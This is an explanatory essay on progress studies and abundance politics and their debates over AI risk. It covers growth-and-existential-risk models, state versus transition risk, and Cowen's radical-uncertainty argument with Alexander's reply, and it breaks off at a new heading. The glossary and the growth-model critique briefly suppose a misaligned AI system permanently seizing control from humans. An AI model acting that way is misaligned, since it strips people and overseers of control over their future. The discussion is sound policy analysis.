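# Progress Studies, Abundance Politics and the Risks of AI

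## What progress studies and abundance politics are

Progress studies is a research and writing community that studies what causes scientific, technological and economic progress, and how to get more of it. Abundance politics is a current in American public policy whose supporters hold that rules and procedures keep essential goods such as housing and electricity scarce, and that government should remove obstacles to building and inventing them. Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen named progress studies in a 2019 essay. Abundance politics grew out of columns that the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson wrote in 2021 and 2022. Many people belong to both groups, which share an impatience with delay and a belief that something went wrong in the United States around 1970.

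Most writers in both movements want artificial intelligence to advance, though a fair number of them also think it could end in catastrophe. Neither movement has an official position on AI, so any view belongs to the person or organisation that expressed it.

### The stagnation thesis

The worry behind progress studies, that progress has slowed, is older than the name. In *The Great Stagnation* (2011), Cowen argued that the American economy had reached a plateau because it had used up its "low-hanging fruit": free land, major inventions such as electricity and refrigeration, and the gains from educating a poorly schooled population. The economic historian Robert Gordon later made a similar case at length. Lovely (2022) retells Gordon's illustration in *Do we need a better understanding of 'progress'?* An American who falls asleep on a farm in 1870 and wakes in 1940 finds electric light, running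 water, telephones and cars. Another who sleeps from 1940 to the 2020s finds air conditioning, a microwave and a smartphone, which are impressive, but daily life has changed much less.

Economists measure the slowdown in two main ways. Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity is the growth in output left after subtracting the contributions of labour, capital and land. If output rises by ten units and extra inputs account for nine, the remaining unit is total factor productivity, which economists treat as a rough gauge of better ideas and methods. *(Un)Happy 50th Anniversary of the Great Stagnation! But There's Hope!* (Pethokoukis, 2023) gives American figures for labour productivity, and *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?* (Cowen and Southwood, 2019) gives them for total factor productivity.

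| Period | Labour productivity, growth per year (Pethokoukis) | Total factor productivity, growth per year (Cowen and Southwood) |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1940s to 1973 | nearly 3% | about 2% |
| 1973 to 1995 | 1.5% | about 0.5% |
| Mid-1990s to early 2000s | 3.3% | at times 2% or more |
| Later years | 1.4% (2005 to 2019) | well below 1% (after the 2008 financial crisis) |

The gap has a large effect over time because growth compounds. Output per hour doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth, but takes about 47 years at 1.5%. The economist Jason Furman, whom Pethokoukis quotes, calculated that American incomes would have been 58% higher in 2013 if productivity had kept growing at its earlier pace after 1973. If that gain had been shared proportionally, the median household would have had an extra $30,000.

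There is little doubt that the measured figures have fallen, but the measures are crude. Cowen and Southwood point out that a new painkiller which gets people back to work is counted as more labour, not as scientific progress. They also note that progress has slowed per head in rich countries but not in the world as a whole, where output rose from under $10 trillion in 1965 to over $80 trillion. The thesis is therefore about the technological frontier in wealthy economies. In a 2011 review of Cowen's book for the Cato Institute, David Henderson objected that official figures leave out a great deal of the value people get from the internet.

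The cause of the slowdown is much harder to settle, and it is what matters to a movement that wants to speed things up. Gordon thinks the slowdown is nobody's fault, since a society can only electrify its houses once. Others blame regulation, timid research funding or a general dislike of risk. Lovely reports a 2020 study by economists at Stanford and MIT, who found that American research productivity had fallen more than fortyfold since the 1930s. Grant paperwork is unlikely to explain a fall that large, and the economists themselves favoured the explanation that the easiest discoveries had already been made. If they are right, better institutions can recover only part of the loss.

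The regulatory account has a timing problem too. At the first progress conference, in 2024, the blogger Scott Alexander asked why productivity growth had slowed so abruptly in the early 1970s if regulation had grown in a roughly straight line. The speaker replied that it was complicated and that public feeling had swung against technology, according to Alexander's *Notes From The Progress Studies Conference* in Astral Codex Ten. Alexander later found another measure of regulation that did jump at about the right time, and an argument that much of the apparent break in the trend is measurement error. None of this refutes the regulatory account, but its proponents are more confident than the evidence warrants.

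By then Cowen was suggesting that the stagnation might be ending, citing advances in AI, solar power, space and biotechnology. Alexander noted that the official statistics did not yet show it.

### The 2019 essay and what grew from it

Collison and Cowen published "We Need a New Science of Progress" in The Atlantic in July 2019. Collison describes it as in some ways a sequel to his earlier article with the physicist Michael Nielsen on why science yields less for the money. The excerpt that Cowen (2019) posted online in *We need a new science of progress* defines progress as the economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organisational advancement that has raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. They complained that knowledge about progress is scattered. Someone who wants to know how to find and train the most talented students must read psychometrics, sociology,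 anthropology, education research and the economics of innovation, and researchers in those fields seldom meet.

The essay included practical questions, such as why Silicon Valley happened in California and not in Boston or Japan, and whether anyone can create such conditions on purpose (the passage appears in New Savanna's *a call for progress studies* (2019)). The answers were meant to be useful, so the essay compared the new field to medicine, which treats patients, rather than to biology, which only has to understand them.

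Academics were mostly annoyed. Historians said they already studied progress, and several critics said the word carries an unstated judgement about whose lives count as improved. Coyle (2019), in *The Puzzle of Economic Progress*, recorded the "righteous indignation" but thought many crucial questions about how economies develop remained open. Cowen replied that the essay discussed its antecedents in at least nine paragraphs, which answers the charge of ignorance but not the objection about who decides what counts as progress.

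Jason Crawford, a technology entrepreneur, did the most to turn the essay into a movement. He had started a blog called The Roots of Progress in 2017, on subjects such as why internal combustion beat steam. He summarized the outlook in a few premises: material progress over the last two centuries is real, it is measured by whether people live longer, healthier, freer lives, and it can continue but is not guaranteed to. The blog became a nonprofit in 2021. The Roots of Progress Institute now trains writers through a fellowship, runs an online forum and holds the annual conference.

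Other institutions followed quickly, and *I wrote a 4k word BBC Future article on Progress Studies* (Lovely, 2022) lists many of them with dates. Ben Southwood and three others launched the online magazine Works in Progress in August 2020, and Stripe's publishing arm took it over in 2022. Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney opened the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, in January 2022 to bring these ideas to policymakers. Part of its early funding came from Emergent Ventures, Cowen's grant programme for individuals and young projects. The institute works on research funding, skilled immigration, biosecurity and emerging technology, so its work included preparing for disasters from early on.

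Universities did not set up departments of progress studies. According to Dean Ball, a policy writer who attended the 2024 conference, Collison said there that progress studies had become more a vibe than an academic field. In Hyperdimensional's *Be Embraced, Ye Millions*, Ball describes the movement's members as a mix of libertarians, centre-left thinkers, technologists, effective altruists and rationalists. Nearly all of them like nuclear power, mRNA medicines and capitalism, and want to reform drug trials and environmental permits.

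### Where abundance politics came from

In a New York Times column of September 2021, Klein argued that American progressives usually try to give people money or vouchers to buy what they need, but take little interest in whether enough of it exists (summarised in Ionescu, 2021, *The Emergence of Supply-Side Progressivism*). For example, a rent subsidy in a city that permits few new flats mostly pushes up rents. Klein wanted progressives to care about invention and supply as much as affordability, and called this supply-side progressivism.

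Thompson supplied the better name, the "abundance agenda", in The Atlantic's *A Simple Plan to Solve All of America's Problems* (2022). The article opens with Thompson queuing in the cold for a COVID test and wondering why a rich country had so few. Thompson then found the same failure to increase supply in medicine, housing, energy and transport. New York opened 28 subway stations between 1900 and 1904, but a century later it needed about 17 years to open three. The agenda deliberately combined the left's concern for welfare, libertarians' suspicion of bad rules, and the right's national ambition.

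Much of the argument is about veto points, which are steps in a decision where someone can block a project, such as a hearing or a lawsuit. Thompson's example from the power sector was a plan for the largest solar plant in the United States, which ran into trouble when environmental groups objected to its possible effect on Nevada's desert tortoises. Federal law requires environmental review of many such projects and lets opponents challenge the review in court. Opponents can delay a project for years even if they lose the case. Astral Codex Ten reports that speakers at the 2024 progress conference put the usual bureaucratic delay for a large solar project at five to ten years.

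The equivalent in housing is the public hearing. In *Derek Thompson on Abundance and a New Political Order* (DiResta, Frazier and colleagues, 2025), Thompson describes a woman in Durham who opposed a development because somebody might feed an apple to her pre-diabetic horse. Fifty existing homeowners come to a hearing like this, while the thousands who would gain from more housing stay at home or do not live in the city yet.

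Thompson accepts that some of the rules are sensible. The environmental laws of the 1970s cleaned the air and water, and followed decades in which governments built motorways through poor districts. *Abundance* (Klein and Thompson, 2025), a public conversation about their book of the same name, returns often to a $42 billion rural broadband programme that had to pass through a 14-stage process. Thompson admits that it is hard to say which stages are stupid, because accurate maps and fairness both matter. This is the most interesting part of the case and also the weakest. Each safeguard can be defended on its own, but the harm comes from their combined effect, and nobody has a rule for choosing which to drop.

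### Shared people, different politics

The movements have grown closer since then. In Publishers Weekly's *A Path Forward for Liberals*, Thompson said that the original article was mainly about medical supplies, housing and energy, and that the idea later spread to science and technology in general, the main subject of progress studies. The Institute for Progress helped host the Abundance 2024 conference. The Roots of Progress Institute lists the Abundance Institute and the Foundation for American Innovation among its partners for the 2026 progress conference. Campaigners for more housing, who call themselves YIMBYs ("yes in my backyard"), belong to both movements.

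Their politics differ. Klein and Thompson write as liberals who want Democrats to win, and they are embarrassed that the five states with the worst homelessness all have Democratic governments while Texas leads in building renewable energy. They want a government that can do more. Thompson's favourite model is Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme that backed several COVID vaccine technologies at once, paid to speed up trials, contracted for special glass to ship the doses in, and gave the vaccines away. Cowen comes from the libertarian tradition, and Crawford from objectivism, the pro-capitalist philosophy of the novelist Ayn Rand. Lovely found the progress community more interested in increasing wealth than in distributing it, and more interested in the technological frontier than in how poor countries catch up.

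The two groups also differ in method. Progress writers tend to ask a historical or economic question and then fund an experiment, such as a research institute that supports its scientists for eight years without conditions. Abundance writers want to change statutes and the habits of officials, and they want results before the next election. Klein argues that a government that cannot deliver within four years will lose power and see its programme undone. This difference affects how each group approaches AI, since progress writers are used to thinking about technologies over centuries, while abundance writers are used to more immediate questions, such as whether a county will approve a substation.

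### The vocabulary of AI risk, and the word "moderate"

*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A plague that killed a tenth of humanity would not ordinarily count, because the survivors could rebuild. Some researchers consider advanced AI an existential risk because a system more capable than people might permanently take control.

*Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Misuse is a separate problem, because an aligned system could still follow a criminal's instructions. Misalignment could lead a system to cause harm that no person wanted.

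*Precaution* means restricting or delaying an activity before anyone has proved it harmful, because the possible harm is grave. Critics answer that delay also harms people, such as patients who die while a good drug awaits approval. Some progress writers go further and argue that stagnation is dangerous.

*Effective altruism* is a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good. It began largely with global poverty, but part of it now gives priority to preventing human extinction, which has made it a main source of money and staff for AI safety. It overlaps with progress studies, which Lovely (2022) compared to effective altruism as it was in about 2012, backed by billionaires and quickly becoming professional. *E/acc*, short for effective accelerationism, is at the other pole from effective altruism. It wants technology, above all AI, to advance as fast as possible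 and rejects nearly all restraint. Progress writers share its enthusiasm for technology but have argued with it over safety.

A "moderate" here is someone between those poles, who treats speed as the default and human welfare as the aim, but allows exceptions. Lovely quotes Crawford as saying that technological progress is "default good", with specific risks to watch for and address. The label may be too generous. Crawford suggested that advanced nanotechnology could give humanity control of the climate, and the possibility that it might add more risk than it removed came up only when Lovely challenged him. Later sections examine whether the label fits, based on which exceptions these writers accept and how much speed they would give up for them.

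For ordinary technologies they have a decent answer, which is to regulate the harm and leave the activity alone. The United States banned supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of sonic booms, and speakers at the 2024 conference wanted it to ban loud booms instead, which would allow quiet supersonic aircraft. This approach works well when anyone can measure the harm, as they can measure a boom with a microphone. No instrument can comparably measure whether a future AI system will stay under human control, and it may be too late to write the rule by the time the harm is obvious.

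Hyperdimensional describes AI as the largest source of disagreement within progress studies, and Ball recalls a chat at the conference that turned into an unplanned debate on AI and existential risk in front of about 40 people. According to Astral Codex Ten, most of the people Alexander met there worried about safety and did not know where AI was heading, but supported it anyway, a little awkwardly, out of loyalty to progress.

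## Is stagnation itself a danger? (2018 to 2022)

Between 2018 and 2022, before ChatGPT was released, several writers argued that standing still is dangerous. They said that nuclear weapons and engineered viruses already make the world dangerous, and that a society that stops inventing remains exposed to those dangers for as long as it lasts. If they were right, slowing down a worrying technology isn't the cautious choice, and there is a reason to press ahead with it apart from loyalty to progress.

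### Cowen's case for growth

In his book *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), Cowen argues that a society should maximise its sustainable rate of economic growth, provided that it respects human rights. He means growth in "Wealth Plus", which he defines as the total value produced over a period (quoted in a review by Schwarz, 2019). Wealth Plus counts leisure, unpaid work at home and the environment as well as GDP.

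The argument starts from the claim that people's well-being matters just as much if they live later. It makes sense for companies to discount future money, but doing the same for a whole society gives absurd results. At a discount rate of 7% a year, a world economy worth $100 trillion in 500 years is worth about 20 cents today. In Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* (2018), Cowen says the right discount rate for well-being is roughly zero.

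Growth then matters enormously because it compounds. An economy that grows at 3% a year for 500 years ends up about 130 times larger than one that grows at 2%. Cowen says, more loosely, that if people a thousand years ago had accepted growth one percentage point lower, everyone today would be in extreme poverty. World growth over that millennium averaged well under 1% a year, so a reduction that large would have made the economy shrink.

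Although Cowen values the far future this highly, he does not put survival ahead of growth, largely because he doubts that civilisation will last very long. When his interviewer, Robert Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, asked for a guess, Cowen imagined a population of about 10 billion lasting for some centuries, but not for 50,000 years. In a talk at Stanford he half-jokingly gave civilisation another 700 or 800 years.

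The value of faster growth depends heavily on that horizon, because it makes a huge difference over 500 years but almost none over a million. Daniel (2021), in *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA*, pointed out that physical limits must end exponential growth within thousands of years, if not hundreds, so a higher growth rate only means reaching those limits sooner. A civilisation that could last for millions of years should care mostly about surviving until it reaches them.

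Cowen relies on the word "sustainable" to cover catastrophe, and he lists the stability of civilisation among the questions that deserve more attention. Early versions of the book also discussed existential risk, but he removed those sections as more thinkers took up the subject, according to Foresight Institute's *Stubborn Attachments*. In Cato Unbound's *what happens when we risk civilization itself* (2019), the economist Eli Dourado raised a question this left open, which was how someone who follows Cowen should treat a gamble that might destroy everything. Dourado thought Cowen would accept some such gambles, since refusing them all would make growth nearly impossible. He floated the option of judging any gamble that could annihilate civilisation by its worst outcome and being neutral about risk everywhere else. Taken literally, that would rule out a great deal, because almost any powerful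 technology carries some small chance of disaster.

### The 2021 exchange with effective altruists

In June 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT, Jason Crawford raised the disagreement on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* (Crawford, 2021). "XR" is short for existential risk. He pictured humanity in a car on the highway of progress. In his account, effective altruists think the car is out of control and want better steering before anyone accelerates, while progress writers think it is already slowing down and want to speed it up again.

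Crawford suspected that effective altruists would make any sacrifice for a slightly lower risk of extinction. He thought that if faster progress could end poverty a century sooner, failing to achieve it would itself be close to a global catastrophe. In the discussion below the post, he called failure to maintain and accelerate progress "a global catastrophic risk, if not an existential one". He was also unsure whether giving up on faster progress would raise or lower the risk of extinction.

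One commenter answered that another century of poverty would be an outrage, but that poverty was normal before industry and did not bring civilisation down, whereas nobody recovers from extinction. Another quoted a 2003 calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years would reduce what a civilisation could achieve by only about 1%. By that reckoning, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

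Crawford called this kind of reasoning a "Pascal's mugging", an argument in which a tiny chance of a vast benefit justifies any sacrifice. He asked whether, by the same logic, a reduction of 0.001% would be worth a delay of 10,000 years. One participant said yes, in the abstract. Another pointed out that Bostrom does not give this sort of calculation total weight, and would not personally accept 10 million years of delay for such a small gain, because everyone now alive would die without the benefits.

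But most of the replies did not depend on tiny probabilities. One participant guessed that AI safety researchers together could remove about three percentage points of existential risk. Others argued that the world spends about 2% of its output on research and development and almost nothing on preventing extinction, so an extra dollar should do more good in the neglected field. Hardly anyone in the thread wanted to stop progress in general. Crawford supported AI safety research and better laboratory biosafety, and thought a short moratorium in a particular field could sometimes make sense.

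Two disagreements remained. Crawford cares more about people who already exist than about people who might, and he wondered whether this was the real crux. It is certainly a large part of the disagreement, because a fifty-year delay is trivial over the lifetime of a galaxy, but people alive today would miss any cure that came too late for them.

The other disagreement was about what anyone can do. Crawford found it much more plausible that people could add a percentage point or two to annual growth than that they could prevent an AI catastrophe, because growth policy has a history and allows experiments. He did not see how to make a technology safe before it was invented. This was a fair worry in 2021, but the long slowdown that inspired progress studies suggests that nobody has a reliable way to raise growth by that much either.

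### MacAskill's climber

Bostrom's calculation assumes that humanity can wait safely and then carry on where it left off. But if each year of waiting brings a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, about ten years of delay would offset the whole percentage point, and 10 million years would leave no realistic chance of survival.

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, took this problem seriously enough to give stagnation a chapter in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). New ideas keep getting harder to find, so steady growth has required more and more researchers. Birth rates are falling, and eventually the supply of researchers will shrink too. Unless AI takes over much of the research, technology could stall for centuries. (Cowen has since argued that the long period of stasis is ending anyway.)

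How dangerous a stall would be depends on what technology exists when it happens. MacAskill compares humanity to a climber on a sheer cliff without ropes, who will tire and fall if she stays where she is and can be safe only at the top. A bad time to stall would be when small groups can make a pandemic virus and nobody yet has good defences. MacAskill worries that stagnation could deprive humanity of a long future, while Crawford also minds the lost prosperity. MacAskill's argument supports developing vaccines and virus detection quickly, but it gives little reason to hurry the technology that makes the viruses.

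Not all effective altruists were as worried. One commenter in the 2021 thread agreed that stagnation lasting centuries deserved attention, but rated it a lot less likely than the other existential risks.

### The growth model, step by step

Leopold Aschenbrenner had already modeled the climber's problem mathematically in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019), written at Columbia University. He asked whether growth makes a catastrophe more or less likely in the long run. Cowen posted the abstract on his blog, Marginal Revolution, the same month (*Existential risk and growth*, 2019).

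The central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per year, given that none has happened yet. In the 2019 version it is

δ = k × C^ε × H^(−β)

where δ is the hazard rate, k is a constant, C is total consumption and H is total spending on safety, on anything from secure laboratories to arms treaties. The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption adds to the danger, and β how strongly safety reduces it. If consumption and safety both double, the hazard rate changes by a factor of 2^(ε−β). When β is larger than ε, growth makes the world safer even if the share spent on safety never changes. When ε is somewhat larger, growth is dangerous unless society moves resources into safety. When ε is much larger and research yields diminishing returns quickly, catastrophe may be unavoidable whatever anyone does.

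The philosopher David Thorstad objected that consumption is the wrong culprit, as Harris (2023), in *Summary*, relates. The worst risks come from technology, and people do not engineer a lethal virus by shopping. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a revision with the economist Philip Trammell, use a hazard rate that they consider robust to this criticism:

δ = k × A^α × x^β

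Here A is the level of technology, measured by the most that society could consume, and x is the fraction it actually consumes. Society gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning products. Since α is positive, each advance in technology makes the world more dangerous if policy stays the same. The model supports growth despite this pessimistic assumption. In the model, β is also greater than α, so society can always reduce the danger by holding consumption steady and spending all the extra output on safety.

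The probability of long-run survival is e^(−X), where X is the hazard rate added up over all future years and e is about 2.718. If X is infinite, catastrophe is certain sooner or later, so survival requires the hazard rate to fall towards zero fast enough to keep X finite.

Speed matters because it determines how long a society spends at each level of technology. If the yearly hazard depends only on that level, total risk is the hazard at each level multiplied by the years spent there, summed over all levels. A society that moves through a dangerous range twice as fast spends half as long in it and bears half the risk. Stagnation is the worst case because the society stays at one level while the risk accumulates. With a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of survival is 37% after 1,000 years and below 1% after 5,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924.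 The yearly danger might be lower, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and enough repeats of the century would presumably end in disaster.

None of this explains why later levels should be safer, and if they are not, speed cannot save anyone. The authors' answer is that safety is a luxury. As people grow richer, each extra unit of consumption means less to them, while their lives become more worth protecting. A parameter called γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Once society has begun to pay for safety, the best policy satisfies

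C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v

where v is the value of civilisation's future. The left side is the benefit of raising consumption by a small percentage, and the right side is the expected harm from the extra danger. Take γ to be 1.5, the value that the authors use. When consumption quadruples, the left side halves, so the hazard rate that society will tolerate must fall by at least half. This happens even if policymakers care little about the distant future.

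In this model, humanity can survive only if γ is greater than 1, as many economists estimate it is. The hazard rate then follows an "existential risk Kuznets curve", named after the pattern in which pollution rises as a country industrialises and falls once it can afford to clean up. Humanity would be near the top of the curve, rich enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing it.

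In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, which starts in 1949, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and peaks roughly 25 years from now. The probability of surviving from today onwards is about 65%. A sudden ten-year jump in technology raises that probability by about 0.7 percentage points, a modest gain for a decade of progress.

With the simulation's values, the same formulas imply that in the rich, safe future, potential output eventually grows by 2% a year but consumption grows by only 0.8%, because a rising share of output goes to safety. The model therefore supports fast growth together with very strict safety policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since part of the benefit of growth is that it brings strict regulation sooner.

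### Where the model breaks down

The result depends on governments responding well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, however fast technology advances. Safety research that simply needs time would behave this way. Civilisation then has a chance if technology advances slowly enough for the safety measures to keep up, but the probability of survival drops to zero if technology accelerates past them.

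There are reasons to doubt that societies will respond well. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing it in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure leaves out a lot, such as products that regulation keeps off the market, but they also cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that finds current policy far from optimal. Shulman had raised a more basic problem, which a commenter quoted in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019). Countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest by their rivals, and the wealth effect does not remove that fear, so they can go on building them however rich they become.

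Growiec and Prettner (2025) note in *The Economics of p(doom)* that the model describes an economy in which humans are still in charge. If an AI system with the wrong goals takes control first, the rich society that would have paid for safety never gets to make that decision. The model's timescale is also awkward for AI. A participant in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* asked why the model runs for centuries when people discuss AI risk in decades.

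In *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a commenter argued that if risk is low today and advanced AI would raise it sharply, stagnation might be better than further growth. In the model, permanent stagnation still ends in catastrophe, but that could take a long time. At a hazard of one in 10,000 a year, civilisation would last 10,000 years on average. Whether that is worse than gambling on a much longer future depends on how much the longer future is worth, which can't be calculated from survival probabilities.

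If people should care more about safety relative to consumption as they get richer, then rich countries today should already be giving safety more weight. Progress writers seldom mention this implication of the wealth effect. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws it from the standard models, but acknowledges Aschenbrenner's reply that faster growth may raise the risk each year while reducing the number of risky years. Calculations of how much risk is worth accepting for growth came later.

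### State risk and transition risk

All of this assumes that the danger comes from being at a certain level of technology. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called this kind of danger *state risk*, which builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, such as a nuclear standoff. He distinguished it from *transition risk*, which comes from making a particular change, however long the change takes. Switching on an untested machine that might explode is a transition risk, and doing it sooner does not make it safer.

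*Survivorship curves and existential risk*, a short paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, recommends reducing state risks as early as possible, but suggests that humanity may want to postpone some transition risks indefinitely if taking them would not reduce state risks.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner add transition risk to their model by making the hazard depend on the speed of technological change raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves the number of years of exposure, so the total stays the same. Going faster reduces the total if ζ is below 1 and, unless policy responds strongly enough, increases it if ζ is above 1. Policy works best when one safety measure covers several experiments. For example, monitoring sewage for new viruses protects against every laboratory in a city, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

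A further revision, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, December 2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Cowen recommended it on Marginal Revolution (*Existential Risk and Growth*, 2025). But the paper adds a qualification, quoted in the business newsletter 2PM (*Strategy*, 2026), that faster growth raises transition risk if the danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The paper finds that some growth is safer than none whenever there is any state risk, but this leaves open whether the safest rate is above or below the present one.

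Suppose humanity must pass through a dangerous stage with a hazard rate of 0.2% a year, and the stage lasts 300 years at normal speed. The total hazard is 0.002 × 300 = 0.6, so the chance of survival is e^(−0.6), or 55%. At double speed, the stage lasts 150 years, the total hazard is 0.3, and the chance of survival is 74%.

If there is also a single dangerous transition, with a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe at either speed, both survival figures shrink by the same proportion, to 38% and 52%. Going faster still helps, although it doesn't reduce the risk from the transition. But if going faster makes the transition more dangerous, the advantage shrinks, and it disappears when the fast route's transition risk reaches about 48%.

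| Risks included | Survival at normal speed (300 years) | Survival at double speed (150 years) |
|---|---|---|
| State risk only | 55% | 74% |
| State risk and a 30% transition risk at either speed | 38% | 52% |
| State risk and a transition risk of 30% at normal speed, about 48% at double speed | 38% | 38% |

The table's increase from 30% to 48% comes from a 150-year difference between the two routes. Nobody proposes to delay AI for that long, so the table doesn't show whether a shorter delay would be worthwhile. Suppose instead that humanity takes the normal route and pauses for ten years before the transition. At a risk of 0.2% a year, those ten years would reduce the chance of survival by about 2%. The pause would still improve the overall chance of survival if it lowered the transition risk from 30% to below 28.6%, so on these numbers a slightly safer transition would be enough to justify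 it.

Much therefore depends on which kind of risk AI poses. In *AI acceleration*, published in Faster, please!, James Pethokoukis treats it as a state risk. If developing AI safely takes ten steps, he argues, taking them in five years instead of 20 means less total time exposed to the danger. That is right if the danger comes from the time spent at each step, but if it comes from taking the steps themselves, going faster avoids none of them and leaves less time to test each one. Crawford made a broader case in 2021, when he suggested that speeding up might be the best way to reduce existential risk because it brings more knowledge, infrastructure and wealth.

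Effective altruists mostly treat AI as a transition risk. They fear that someone will build a system more capable than people before anyone knows how to align it, and they think preparation can make that moment safer. Not all of them concluded that AI should slow down. One commenter in the 2021 thread observed that delay helps if alignment research is improving the odds but hurts if relations between countries are deteriorating, and preferred to fund alignment work directly.

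Trammell and Aschenbrenner are closer to the effective altruists on this point than some of their readers are. *Existential Risk and Growth*, their conference slides from January 2025, gives "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of transition risk. The slides also list three conditions for the model to support faster AI. AI must speed up technology across the board. The danger must depend mainly on the level of technology, or rise not much more than in proportion to the speed of development. And policymakers must strike the right balance between consumption and safety. The last condition is the hardest to believe, and the slides cite Shulman and Thornley against it. Someone who accepts all three could still favour strict rules on the use of AI, or a slowdown in particular parts of its development.

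AI probably carries both kinds of risk. Gan (2026) assumes this in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, which models one danger for every month a deployed system runs and a separate danger for each advance to a stronger system. Slowing down adds months of the first danger and, by itself, does not reduce the second. The extra time is worth having only if safety research makes AI safer in the meantime, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much safer a month of research makes it.

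## The argument from radical uncertainty (2023 onwards)

The calculations about state risk and transition risk all need numbers, such as a hazard rate or the odds that a transition ends badly. In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can supply such numbers for AI because the uncertainty is radical, meaning too deep for any well-founded probability. He thought development should go ahead anyway. His Marginal Revolution post, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, makes several claims without separating them, and some are much better than others.

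### Cowen's post, claim by claim

Cowen begins the post by arguing that most Americans alive today have lived only in physical safety under American dominance, without truly radical technological change. He thinks AI will bring such change, and that Ukraine and Taiwan may determine whether that safety lasts. He predicts that people who have never lived through "moving history" will panic, but he expects the good to outweigh the bad by a considerable margin.

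His main claim is that nobody can forecast the long-run effects of a radical technology. When the printing press appeared, no one really foresaw that it would help bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, or spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. People would still choose to have the press if they could run history again. They would also choose fire, although anyone who thought hard about it beforehand could have made it sound like a terrible idea.

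Cowen concludes that every specific scenario is unlikely and recommends "radical agnosticism". He says that extinction is a distant possibility, like every other future anyone might describe, so people should not be very impressed that it is possible.

Cowen also explains why intelligent people talk themselves into fear. Destruction is easier to describe than how a complicated society would adapt and hold together, so the longer someone argues about the future from a blank slate, the darker it looks. At some point, he says, a person's "inner Hayekian" should step in, a reference to Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that no planner can gather all the knowledge scattered through a society.

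An obvious objection is that nobody should board a plane without knowing whether it can land. Cowen answers that the quiet period is ending whatever anyone does about AI, so people will face radical uncertainty anyway and may as well get something in return. He adds that AI might help with other existential risks.

Lastly, he expected a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem if the United States waited. He saw no hope of an international agreement, since governments could not revive the World Trade Organization, make the United Nations work or stop the war in Ukraine. He returned to this theme in March 2026 in "How to Lose the AI Arms Race", a column for The Free Press about rivals who will not slow down.

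Cowen supports alignment research, much as he would support improving any other technology, and had already funded some of it through Emergent Ventures.

Several of these claims are themselves forecasts. Cowen allows that people can predict the short term, if imperfectly, so he can consistently say that the quiet period will end soon. It is harder to see how he can know that AI's benefits will outweigh its harms, because that is the kind of long-run prediction he says nobody can make.

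### The alien starship

Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander said people had made the same mistake about when AI would arrive, assuming it was far off because nobody knew the date. He put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%, so he also expected things to turn out all right, but he objected to the reasoning. He could not work out the strongest version of the argument, so he tried three versions.

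Cowen might be relying on a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases. Alexander imagines that astronomers have spotted an alien starship, 100 miles long, approaching Earth. Nobody has a base rate for that, but it would be odd to conclude that the ship is harmless. For AI, the base rate depends on which cases count as similar. Humanity has made perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture and survived them all, which suggests a risk near zero. But by Alexander's count, a more intelligent human species has replaced a less intelligent one about a dozen times, and the older species died out each time, which suggests a risk near 100%.

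Or Cowen might be counting scenarios. The aliens could be scientists, missionaries, long dead, or in need of uranium. If someone can think of 100 possibilities and the aliens kill everybody in only one of them, the risk looks like 1%. Thinking of another 100 in which some people survive would lower it to half a percent, although nothing about the ship would have changed.

The remaining possibility is that Cowen treats anything unproven as impossible. Alexander compares this to how doctors reasoned at the start of the COVID pandemic, when they found no study showing that the virus spread between people and told the public not to worry.

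Alexander is right about all three. Cowen's claim that every possibility is distant holds only for possibilities described in detail. Any particular lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, yet somebody usually wins. Similarly, each detailed story about extinction can be very unlikely even if extinction itself is not, because the probability of extinction covers all of those stories together.

But Alexander goes too far when he adds that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. His rule gives extinction a probability of one half if the only other possibility is survival, but one third if survival is divided into flourishing and mere survival. The result depends on how the possibilities are divided, which is the fault he found in counting scenarios, so total uncertainty alone does not determine a probability.

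Consistency does limit the estimates a person can hold. A commenter on a later defence of Cowen pointed out that someone who sees a 10% chance of one day having good reason to put the risk above 5% cannot put it below 0.5% today, because 10% of 5% is 0.5%. To hold an estimate as low as one in 10,000, a person must be very sure that no alarming evidence will appear.

### A critic who mostly agrees

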